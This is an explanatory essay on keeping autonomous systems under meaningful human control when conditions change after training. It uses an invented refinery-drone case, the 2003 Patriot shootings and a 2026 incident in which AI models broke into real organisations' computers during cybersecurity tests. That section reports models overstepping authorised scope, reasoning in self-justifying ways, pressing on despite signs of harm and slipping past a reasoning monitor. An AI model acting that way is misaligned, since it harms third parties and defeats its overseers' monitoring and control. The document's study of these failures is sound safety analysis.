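# Human control of autonomous systems when conditions change after training

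## What human control and a changed environment mean

An autonomous system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to the reasons of responsible people, who understand the system and can be held accountable for what it does. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate weapons that select their own targets. Engineers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. Many such systems learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error, and their builders have observed that behaviour mostly under training conditions. When conditions in use differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift, people may lose control that had seemed secure.

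In an invented case, a refinery runs twelve drones that photograph storage tanks and pipework for cracks. The manufacturer trained the flight software by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to favour the actions that earned more. The reward rose with each tank wall photographed sharply and fell whenever a drone flew over people or failed to return when recalled. All the training took place in daylight and clear air, with a strong radio link. Three operators watch the fleet from a control room and can redirect a drone, close off an area to it or recall it. One afternoon a pump catches fire. Smoke covers half the site, and the radio link drops out for seconds and then for minutes. The plant manager still wants the drones in the air, because the fire crew needs to know which tanks are hot.

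### Tracking and tracing

Whether anyone controls the fleet that afternoon depends on what control requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential paper, sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. It adapts both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own, which is why a phobia or brainwashing can excuse them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that mechanism.

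Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The drones could have the same flaw. If the staff wore orange vests in every training flight, the software might have learned to avoid orange rather than people. On a clear day, the drones would then appear to follow the rule against flying over people, but they could break it in smoke, where the vests look grey.

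The reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, managers or legislators, as well as the operator's. A drone that stays below a legal height limit against its operator's wishes may be tracking the right reasons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system that does not track such reasons is outside meaningful human control, even if it does its job superbly.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and sees that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the army's concern, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Similarly, at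 the refinery, the manufacturer's engineer knows that no training flight ever met smoke, but the shift supervisor, who would be blamed for an accident, thinks the drones can fly in any weather.

Tracing an autonomous system's behavior to a responsible person requires that the person be trained for the role and that the system make it feasible to act on that training. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates this with the death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in 2018. Declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible after the fact would not amount to tracing.

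A stop button alone meets neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. If each operator has a button that lands the whole fleet, the drones' flying still does not respond to anyone's reasons between presses, so tracking depends entirely on someone pressing at the right moment. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that a person with the power to pause or stop a system may lack the information to judge when to use it. Three operators looking at twelve grey screens lack that information because they cannot tell whether a drone is above a tank or above the yard where the staff have gathered. Having the button does not help them understand how the software behaves in smoke, so it does not help with tracing. If the link is down, the stop signal may also never reach the drones.

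Even if the order arrives and the drone obeys, that is not quite tracking, because "reasons" has two meanings. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, a woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theories of responsibility behind it do. Suppose an operator mistakes smoke for harmless steam and sends a drone through it, towards people she cannot see. If the drone flies on, it obeys her order but fails to track her normative reasons. Obedience is much easier to observe than tracking, which is one motive for using separate words for them.

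### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot build a system directly from either condition. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tries to make the conditions usable in engineering by proposing four properties of the combined system of people and machines. The properties came from structured discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, not from experiments.

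The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stay inside it. This extends the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system is approved to work, to cover what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but should not be. The refinery's drones may be able to film the faces of injured staff, and the moral domain covers whether they should.

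People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, of who is in charge and of each other's limits. If an operator expects a drone to fly home by itself when the link fails, but its software makes it hover and wait for orders, neither the operator nor the software will bring it home.

The property most relevant to changed conditions is that a person's ability to control a system should at least match their authority to control it, and their authority should at least match their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that final authority without ability achieves little, as with a driver who may take over at any time but has stopped paying attention to the road. Smoke and a failing link similarly reduce the operators' ability minute by minute, while their authority and responsibility on paper stay the same.

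Finally, there should be explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are accountable for it, and an investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. At the refinery, that means keeping a record of who approved daylight-only training and who ordered the flights during the fire.

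According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system must have each of the four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four may not be enough. They leave open how much of each property a given setting requires.

This openness contributes to a common complaint that the concept is too vague to use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that interpretations have been diverging as more fields adopt the idea, and proposes general operating principles to bring them together. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expertise in its inner workings. He adds that weighing the reasons may not single out one best action. For example, a drone with ten minutes of battery could photograph the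 hottest tank or return while the link holds, and there may be no fact about which is better, in which case tracking does not favour either option. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood considers a new label for the same underlying idea.

Wood himself objects that the concept, on some readings, demands too much. Groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want human control over each individual attack. He calls this a ban in disguise, because it would forbid anti-missile systems that armed forces already run without anyone supervising each shot. He also finds the tracking condition too strong. An office thermostat cannot detect that a visitor's illness gives its owner a reason to want the room warmer, yet the owner controls it and is at fault for forgetting if the visitor shivers. Similarly, wind can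 carry a bullet off course, and a concept of control that ruled out such cases would be useful only in calm weather. For Wood, people keep control by fixing in advance where, when and against what a system may act.

This objection is partly mistaken, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the demand for a person at every decision. They also allow the surroundings to contribute to control, as when separate lanes keep cyclists away from an automated car that cannot handle them. The rest of the objection is serious, but it depends on knowing how the system will behave. The thermostat example is persuasive because the owner knows what the thermostat will do on any given day. Likewise, the deployers in Wood's examples know their machine's weaknesses and keep it away from places where those weaknesses matter, and Wood excludes systems that keep learning in use. The shift supervisor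 at the refinery does not know what the drones do in smoke. Limits set in advance give control to people who can predict how the system will behave within them, and distribution shift makes that prediction less reliable.

### What can change

For a system that only labels things, the environment has changed when P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph of a tank wall, y is the correct answer, "crack" or "no crack", and P gives the probability of each pair. These probabilities can change in two ways. Smoke produces photographs that hardly ever occurred in training, which changes P(x), the probability of an input. Heat blisters the paint, so a dark line that used to mean a crack now mostly means a blister. This changes P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the photograph.

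A drone also acts, and where it flies decides what it sees next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state s, the system receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The joint probability of all five splits into factors:

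p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a distribution shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. Earlier work reached a similar list of factors using the idea of a "context". In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a context is a setting that fixes the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) lets the context alter observations as well.

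The refinery fire changes all four. In training, every flight began at the landing pad with a full battery. Now the crew launches half-charged drones from the road outside the fence, so the starting state, p(s₀), has changed. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), have changed because hot air rises above the burning pump, and a throttle setting that used to hold a drone level now lifts it by several metres. The reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′), changes when people want something different. In training, covering all the tanks earned the most reward, but this afternoon one picture of the right valve is worth more than the other eleven drones' work combined.

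Smoke between the lens and the tank changes the observation mechanism, p(o | s), because the same tank now produces a different image. The failing link changes it too. A drone receives an operator's order as an observation, so when the link drops, the same state (the operator has ordered a recall) produces a different observation (silence). A change in the observation mechanism can therefore impair the drone's view of its task and its reception of orders at the same time.

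Wibowo and colleagues add a fifth place where change can occur, p(a | s, o), in which the same learned software chooses differently because of how it runs, for example after engineers compress it to fit a smaller chip. Wibowo and colleagues also separate what changes from when it changes. For example, smoke may already cover the site at launch, or the link may fade in mid-flight.

Some shifts do not change what the system observes. Wibowo and colleagues give an example with two possible positions, left and right. Before the change, the machine starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Afterwards, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The two changes cancel out, so the camera still shows "left" with probability 0.7. Software that only compares incoming pictures with the training pictures cannot detect the change until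 the machine moves and the view shifts in the wrong direction.

Tracing responsibility depends on who should have foreseen the change, which this mathematics does not determine. The refinery foresaw dusk, and its manual tells operators to land the fleet before sunset, so a supervisor who flies anyway is plainly responsible. Smoke was foreseeable, because refineries can catch fire, but it was neglected. For such cases Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility back in time, as with a drunk driver who could no longer decide anything at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who could have inspected the cockpit systems beforehand, and did not, is responsible for ending up in a machine that prevents him from avoiding a collision. If the fault lay in design or maintenance, responsibility traces to the people who did that work rather than to the pilot. By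 the same reasoning, responsibility in the smoke case traces to whoever approved daylight-only training for a site full of fuel.

There are also changes that nobody listed. For example, the fire crew's foam might cover the painted markers that the drones use to find their landing pads. No one skipped a check for foam, because no one had thought of it. But someone did decide to fly without a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or returning that a system adopts when it cannot safely continue. That person can be held responsible for the decision without having predicted the foam. Neglected and unlisted changes are usually hard to distinguish, and after an accident the parties will have every incentive to argue about which kind occurred.

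### Competence and responsiveness

A change in conditions can reduce a system's competence or its responsiveness. Competence is how well the system performs its assigned task in given conditions. Responsiveness is how reliably it follows, in those conditions, the instructions and limits that the responsible people have set, including an order to stop. The drones could lose either, both or neither in the smoke.

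If the drones keep both competence and responsiveness, they steer by their heat cameras, bring back usable pictures, stay clear of the gathered staff and land when recalled. If they lose only competence, they wander between the tanks and return grey pictures, but they still land when an operator orders them to, and the refinery loses an inspection. If they lose both, they drift over the yard and don't respond to the recall. That is dangerous, though the useless pictures at least alert the control room. If they lose only responsiveness, they fly through the smoke, photograph every tank, pass low over the staff and carry on after the recall. The control room then has less warning, because the pictures are still excellent.

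Several faults could produce that last behaviour. The recall may not reach the drones. It may reach them but have no effect, because every recall in training came with a clear picture, so the software learned to act only when it had both. Or the drones may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in daylight, a fault known as goal misgeneralisation.

A drone that loses its link can still be responsive if it follows instructions given before take-off, such as to land after thirty seconds without a signal. Responsiveness and competence are not fully independent, however, because carrying out an order takes skill. Smoke may leave a drone unable to navigate back to its pad but still able to descend where it is. A test of responsiveness therefore has to use an order that the system can still execute, or it will measure competence instead. Responsiveness is also not enough for meaningful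 human control. A drone may obey its operator perfectly and still not meet the tracing condition if the operator does not know how it behaves in smoke.

Most experiments on distribution shift measure only competence. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in simple grid worlds, altered known components and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component they altered. They conclude that good results under one kind of shift do not establish robustness to another. Their adaptation score combines performance before and after the change with the speed and extent of recovery. Performance means reward earned on the task, so the score does not measure whether a system obeys an order to stop. If the task were taking sharp photographs, a score of this kind would rank the drones that covered every tank highest, even though they flew on over the staff.

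## How a changed environment defeats control

Suppose an operator at the burning refinery wants to keep the drones away from the yard where the staff have gathered. She has to see that a drone is heading there, decide what will turn it, send the order and check that the drone has turned. If it hasn't, she tries something else. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) reduces it to sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated in that order. A person sets the loop's goal and must be able to change it when conditions mean it can't be met.

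Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is a weaker requirement than meaningful human control, because a person could get what she wants from a system she does not understand and could not answer for. So a working loop is not sufficient for meaningful human control, though it is necessary wherever control depends on correcting the system while it runs.

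At the refinery, each drone's control loop sits inside the operators' slower one. The drone's software reads its camera and picks a throttle setting many times a second, while the operators watch the results and occasionally step in. A fault in the drone's loop mostly reduces its competence, so it flies badly or photographs the wrong thing. A fault in the operators' loop can leave the drones just as competent. Either the drones stop following orders, which is a loss of responsiveness, or the operators don't send orders that the drones would have followed.

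### What the drone and the operator see

Smoke affects the drone's loop first. The software may mistake the edge of a smoke bank for a tank wall and photograph it, which is a loss of competence. If it also fails to recognise the staff in their greyed vests, the rule against flying over people no longer protects them, so responsiveness is reduced as well.

Sensing can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a grey screen. According to Chin and colleagues, readings may be too coarse, too old, or consistently missing the same part of the scene. They give the example of a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app. Few elderly passengers use the app, so the company cuts services they need. The refinery could make a similar mistake because the drones return their sharpest pictures from places with clear air, which would give the control room its best view of the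 tanks that are not on fire.

The operator also relies on her own picture of what a drone will do next and how it will react to an order, which safety engineers call the controller's process model. The term belongs to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which the engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. In the associated technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts draw the control loops, list the orders that could lead to harm and work back to the causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

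Barrett and colleagues explain that when the controller is a person, the process model is her understanding of the system, based on education and experience. It includes how the system responds to orders and how accurate its feedback is. They list several things she may get wrong about an AI system, including its goals, capabilities, past behaviour and any distribution shift. In their scenario for distribution shift, conditions change after training, but the controller assumes they have not. The system generalises poorly and the monitoring does not detect it. She does not know that her understanding is now incomplete, and the safety procedures no longer fit the system's behaviour.

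This scenario requires both the system and the monitoring to fail. If smoke made the drones fly erratically and the control room saw it at once, the operators would ground the fleet. If they did not notice, an order that used to be safe could do harm. For example, an order to climb five metres moves a drone out of everyone's way in clear air, but above the burning pump, where hot air is already lifting the drone, the same order could carry it into thick smoke.

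Barrett and colleagues describe two ways a controller's process model can be wrong. The controller may overestimate the system and rely on it for work it cannot do, or underestimate it and use safeguards designed for a weaker system. Overestimation usually shows up as a failed task. Underestimation may go unnoticed until the system does something nobody thought it could do.

Feedback would normally correct a mistaken view of the situation, but a change in conditions can make the feedback misleading too. In training, a drone that could see the tank could also see the people below and receive its orders, so a sharp photograph was a good sign that everything else was in order. In the fire, a good picture from a heat camera no longer means that the drone is safe. Location reports can also mislead, since a position that arrives thirty seconds late shows the drone above a tank when it is already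 over the yard. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs might warn the operators, provided the detectors themselves work in smoke.

### Whether the order arrives and takes effect

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a controller can go wrong in four ways: failing to give a necessary order, giving an unnecessary one, giving an order at the wrong time, or keeping an order in force for too long or too short a time. STPA has a separate class for orders that the system does not carry out, or carries out badly. Distribution shift can cause both kinds of problem, and they need different remedies.

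The drones might land promptly if recalled, but an operator who does not realise how bad the smoke is will not recall them. Even an operator who does realise may hold back because the fire crew needs the pictures. Barrett and colleagues count this reluctance among the causes of lost control, in which people see that they should take a system offline but keep it running because they depend on it.

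Orders can also arrive too late. A drone flying at ten metres per second travels 300 metres during a thirty-second dropout. According to Barrett and colleagues, a controller who cannot react in time may have to act on predictions. She bases these on her process model, so a failing link makes her depend more on that model just as the fire is making it less accurate.

The link between the person and the machine is part of the environment. At the refinery, it is a radio signal crossing a site that is on fire. If conditions there disrupt the signal, the operators can lose both their view of the drones and their means of correcting them. For AI systems more generally, Barrett and colleagues expect orders and feedback to travel over internet connections, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors can interfere.

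Operators in a control room cannot tell whether a recall failed to reach a drone or arrived and had no effect. A stronger radio or a standing instruction to land when the link is lost would restore some control in the first case, but a stronger radio would not help in the second. Barrett and colleagues list several possible causes of the second case. The system may pursue only some of the goals that people intended, rank them differently, or have goals of its own and follow orders only when they do not interfere with those goals. All of these are losses of responsiveness, and only experiments can show how often systems that obey a stop order in training ignore one in new settings.

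Barrett and colleagues also include cases where a system fails to carry out an order because the order would cause harm. Suppose an operator with an outdated map of the fire recalls a drone along a route that now passes low over the firefighters, and the drone stays where it is. It has become less responsive, although it may be tracking her normative reasons better than if it had obeyed. Even so, she has lost something, because she cannot tell from the control room whether the next refusal will be a good one.

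Barrett and colleagues offer their list as prompts for analysts and do not estimate how often each cause occurs. They consider one human controller and one AI-containing system in operation, and they demonstrate the list on a hypothetical AI agent that monitors chat messages for bomb threats. An analyst could use the list to find weak points in the refinery's plans before a fire, but would need other evidence to say which was most likely to fail.

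### Having enough responses

Even if every link works, the operator needs an order that fits the problem. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states or actions available. In a simple version, a controller faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses. Suppose that, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The number of different outcomes, O, that she has to accept is then at least

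O ≥ D / R

To guarantee a single acceptable outcome, operators need at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Suppose the operators of a refinery's drones have three responses: they can redirect a drone, close off an area or recall the drone. During a fire, they face smoke, rising hot air, half-charged batteries and a failing communications link. If each of these needs a different remedy, at least one will lead to an outcome the operators did not want. One response may deal with several disturbances, which then count as one.

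Chin and colleagues illustrate the law with a heating system. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may not be powerful enough for a blizzard, and a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a day will respond too slowly. They argue that the law concerns what a system will actually do, its effective variety, rather than what it can do, its intrinsic variety. For example, an army may have enough troops to stop an attack but be unable to move them to the right place in time. The refinery's control panel always offers three orders, but none of them can reach a drone during a dropout, so the fire reduces the number of usable responses while adding disturbances.

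Many small disturbances at once can have the same effect, as when three operators have to supervise twelve struggling drones. Chin and colleagues accept that no real system can counteract every disturbance, and answer in part that people must be able to change their goals. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may still save the holiday by trying another road, taking a later flight, or going home and booking again.

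A less demanding goal can also reduce the number of responses required. If the plant manager wants nobody hurt and sharp pictures of every tank, the drone may need a different response to each of smoke, hot air and weak batteries. If she gives up the pictures and asks only that nobody be hurt, landing at once may deal with all three. A fallback can therefore help against changes that nobody has listed, but only where the fallback is itself safe. A drone above the yard or the flames cannot safely land where it is.

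The manufacturer could instead give the drones more ways to respond without waiting for an order. Chin and colleagues warn that greater freedom of action, while helping a subsystem deal with disturbances, also creates more opportunities for it to depart from what its owner wants. At the refinery, a drone that can choose its own route around the smoke is likely to perform better in a fire, but it could also choose a route over the staff.

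### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, identifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew members, as Fox News reported. Another battery wrongly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The batteries' software followed rules written by engineers and was not a trained model, so this is not distribution shift in the sense used so far. But the case shows how an automated system and its operators can fail together when conditions change.

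The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance and released a summary of its classified report. According to SpaceNews, the Board found that the systems for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed poorly, and that nobody could combine the data from Patriot's radar and the other sensors on the battlefield. The Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootings, and that the troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

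The control loop was therefore weak at several points. The system misidentified aircraft, which was a failure of competence. The operators lacked the combined data that might have exposed the mistake, and a person who sees only the radar's label for an aircraft has little basis for disputing it. The system also had so much autonomy that the operators had too small a part in the decision and less chance to correct a wrong label before the missile launched. The findings that SpaceNews describes don't point to a loss of responsiveness, since they don't include a battery that ignored an order to hold fire.

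Fox News reported that the Patriot batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and that the Board considered the system a "substantial success" in the fighting. A score that counted only destroyed missiles would not have revealed the problem.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Board contrasted the Cold War task of defending Europe with the offensive operations that American forces now carried out, and concluded that Patriot needed to be more mobile. This changed environment may also have made identification harder, since an advancing army has many of its own aircraft overhead, but that is an inference, as the Board's remark was about movement.

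The identification failures were foreseeable. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Board called the problem behind the shootings "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough support to fix it. Responsibility therefore extends beyond the crews on duty to the officials who knew of the weakness and kept the system in service without fixing it. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's general warning that, after an accident, organisations tend to focus on the event that triggered it and leave alone the practices that allowed the weakness to persist.

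### The test environments of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that some of its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The exercises test how well a model can attack computers before Anthropic releases it. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environments, the models did have access, and they reached the systems of three real organisations.

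The main change was in the dynamics. Actions that would have been harmless in a closed exercise now affected other people's computers. The observations changed much less, because realistic-looking targets are common in such exercises.

The first weakness was how people had set the limits. The prompts did not say where the models could search or which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic relied on the isolation of the test environment to keep the models away from real organisations. The environment turned out not to be isolated, so a model could reach those organisations' systems without breaking any written instruction. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

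Both companies were also wrong about the system, and did not know about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do unaided. Leaving the safeguards off was reasonable only if the environment was closed, so the false belief about the network made that decision dangerous too.

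The test logs recorded what the models did, but this feedback did not reach anyone in time. Some of the runs dated from April, and Anthropic began reviewing the logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The first review covered 141,006 runs but missed another set, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

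The incidents show that the models' competence carried over from the imagined setting to the real one. Nobody sent a correction during the runs, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the incidents do not show whether the models would have obeyed an order to stop.

It is less clear how far the models were at fault, and Anthropic has changed its mind. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and their written reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on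 the task even when this could cause harm.

The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the original record, changed the evidence and observed what it did next. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the setting was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

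These experiments measured what the models were willing to do rather than how well they did it, so they are more informative about responsiveness than the usual studies of distribution shift. However, they varied the evidence about the setting and did not test an order to stop. Opus 4.7 appears to have been fairly responsive to limits once it had information about them. The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying because better information made so little difference.

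Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

A supervisor who learns about a situation mainly through the system is likely to share the system's mistakes. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the reasoning, the monitor also concluded that the setting was a simulation. The Patriot crews faced a similar difficulty.

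The open connection was foreseeable, since it is an ordinary fault in a test network. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. How each model would react was harder to predict, because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no solution inside the permitted area.

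The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four incidents to the supply of test environments rather than to separate failures by models, since the same outside firm built all four environments. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it is hard to explain by the network alone why the models behaved differently in the reruns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Better isolation would not have prevented those actions, because the testers had deliberately given the model access. Most of the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has given the independent evaluation organisation METR access to its records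 and staff for a separate investigation.

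## The view that training in changing environments preserves control

The refinery's drones had never flown in smoke before the fire. One remedy is to include smoke in the training, along with wind, darkness, weak batteries and many other conditions. Supporters of this view argue that this can work even though nobody can list every change a system will meet. If the training environments differ in enough ways, any habit that depends on a passing feature, such as orange vests or still air, will fail in some of them, and training will remove it. The habits that remain must depend on things that stay the same. These can include human instructions, because a recall means "come back" in any weather.

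In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) make a practical case of this kind for the US Army. Earlier planning software relied on hand-written rules, so each new weapon or tactic required slow and costly reprogramming. They would prefer software that learns from simulated battles, using a simulator that can randomise conditions during training and imitate real terrain, visibility and communications. The features they list do not include a way to vary a commander's orders or to check that the trained system stops when told to.

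### Choosing the training environments

The methods all start from a simulator with adjustable settings, such as wind speed, smoke density and battery charge. One combination of settings is an environment, e. A policy, π, is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. The return, V(π, e), is the average total reward the policy earns in that environment. The methods differ in how they choose e.

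In domain randomisation, the developer sets a range for each setting and a probability p(e) for each combination. The simulator draws an environment before every flight, the software flies in it, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more. Over many flights the policy approaches the solution of

max_π Σ_e p(e) · V(π, e)

This is an average, so a policy can do badly in a rare environment and still score close to the maximum. Random settings can also leave out whole types of environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give the example of a simulator that scatters blocks at random. It hardly ever builds the long walls of a maze, so the software gets almost no practice in mazes.

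Worst-case training replaces the average with the lowest score:

max_π min_e V(π, e)

A second program, the adversary, searches for settings that lower the policy's return, and the policy trains on those settings. But the adversary lowers the return most by making the task impossible. In a maze, for example, it walls off the exit, and the policy learns nothing from failing.

Automatic environment design by regret avoids this. Regret is the gap between the best return that any policy could earn in an environment and the return that this policy earns there. Training then aims for

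min_π max_e [V*(e) − V(π, e)]

where V*(e) is the best possible return in e. An impossible environment has no regret, because nobody could have done better. The table shows how the three objectives can lead to different choices, using invented scores for three ways of inspecting the tanks.

| Behaviour | Clear air (90% of training) | Smoke (9%) | Hurricane (1%) | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
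|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flight with an ordinary camera | 100 | 20 | 0 | 91.8 | 0 | 60 |
| Slower flight with a heat camera | 90 | 80 | 0 | 88.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Never taking off | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |

Domain randomisation favours the fast drone, which is nearly useless in smoke. Worst-case training favours the drone that stays on its pad, because it at least survives the hurricane undamaged. Minimising the largest regret favours the heat camera.

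In practice nobody knows V*(e), so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together: an adversary, a protagonist and an antagonist. The protagonist is the system the developer wants. The adversary chooses the environment's settings, and the other two each make several attempts in it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Since the adversary gains only from environments that the antagonist can handle and the protagonist cannot, it tends to produce problems just beyond the protagonist's current ability, and harder ones as the protagonist improves. But if the antagonist is weak, the estimate is too low, and the adversary may miss environments where the protagonist could do much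 better.

Dennis and colleagues trace the three objectives to older rules for deciding under ignorance: Laplace's advice to treat unknown cases as equally likely, Wald's to prepare for the worst case, and Savage's to minimise the largest regret. They also prove that if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the largest regret produces such a policy. The other two rules don't guarantee this.

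### Adapting during use

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, object that experts must foresee the changes in order to choose which settings the simulator varies. The real change may fall outside a narrow range, but a wide one requires a larger model and far more training. Hansen and colleagues prefer to let the system keep learning during use. However, there is usually no reward signal then, because nobody is scoring each photograph during a refinery fire, for example.

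Their software has a feature extractor, which turns camera images into a compact description, and two parts that work from the description. One part chooses actions. The other compares the descriptions before and after an action and predicts what the action was. The software can always check this prediction, because it took the action itself. During training the algorithm minimises

J + αL

where J is the loss on the task, L is the error in predicting actions and α sets the balance between them. In use, J is no longer available, so the software minimises L alone. That changes the feature extractor, while the part that chooses actions stays as it was. The method improved results in 31 of 36 test environments, but the results were task returns, which measure competence.

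L does not depend on whether the system obeys anyone. If a drone's orders pass through the same feature extractor as its images, an update that helps it see through smoke could also change how it reacts to a recall order, and the prediction error would not reveal this. Engineers could instead send orders along a separate path that never changes, but the drone would then respond to a given order only as well as it had learned to in training.

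Other systems adapt while their weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey systems that read a record of their recent actions and results and infer from it what the current conditions require. When conditions change partway through, the older part of the record can mislead. Twenty minutes of flying in still air is poor evidence about the throttle setting to use above a fire. Run and Ding argue that such a system must also work out which of its evidence still applies, and that good results on new but stable tasks do not show that it can. Software that learns to discount old information must not discount old orders too, because an instruction to stay out of the yard holds until someone withdraws it, whereas a wind reading goes out of date within minutes.

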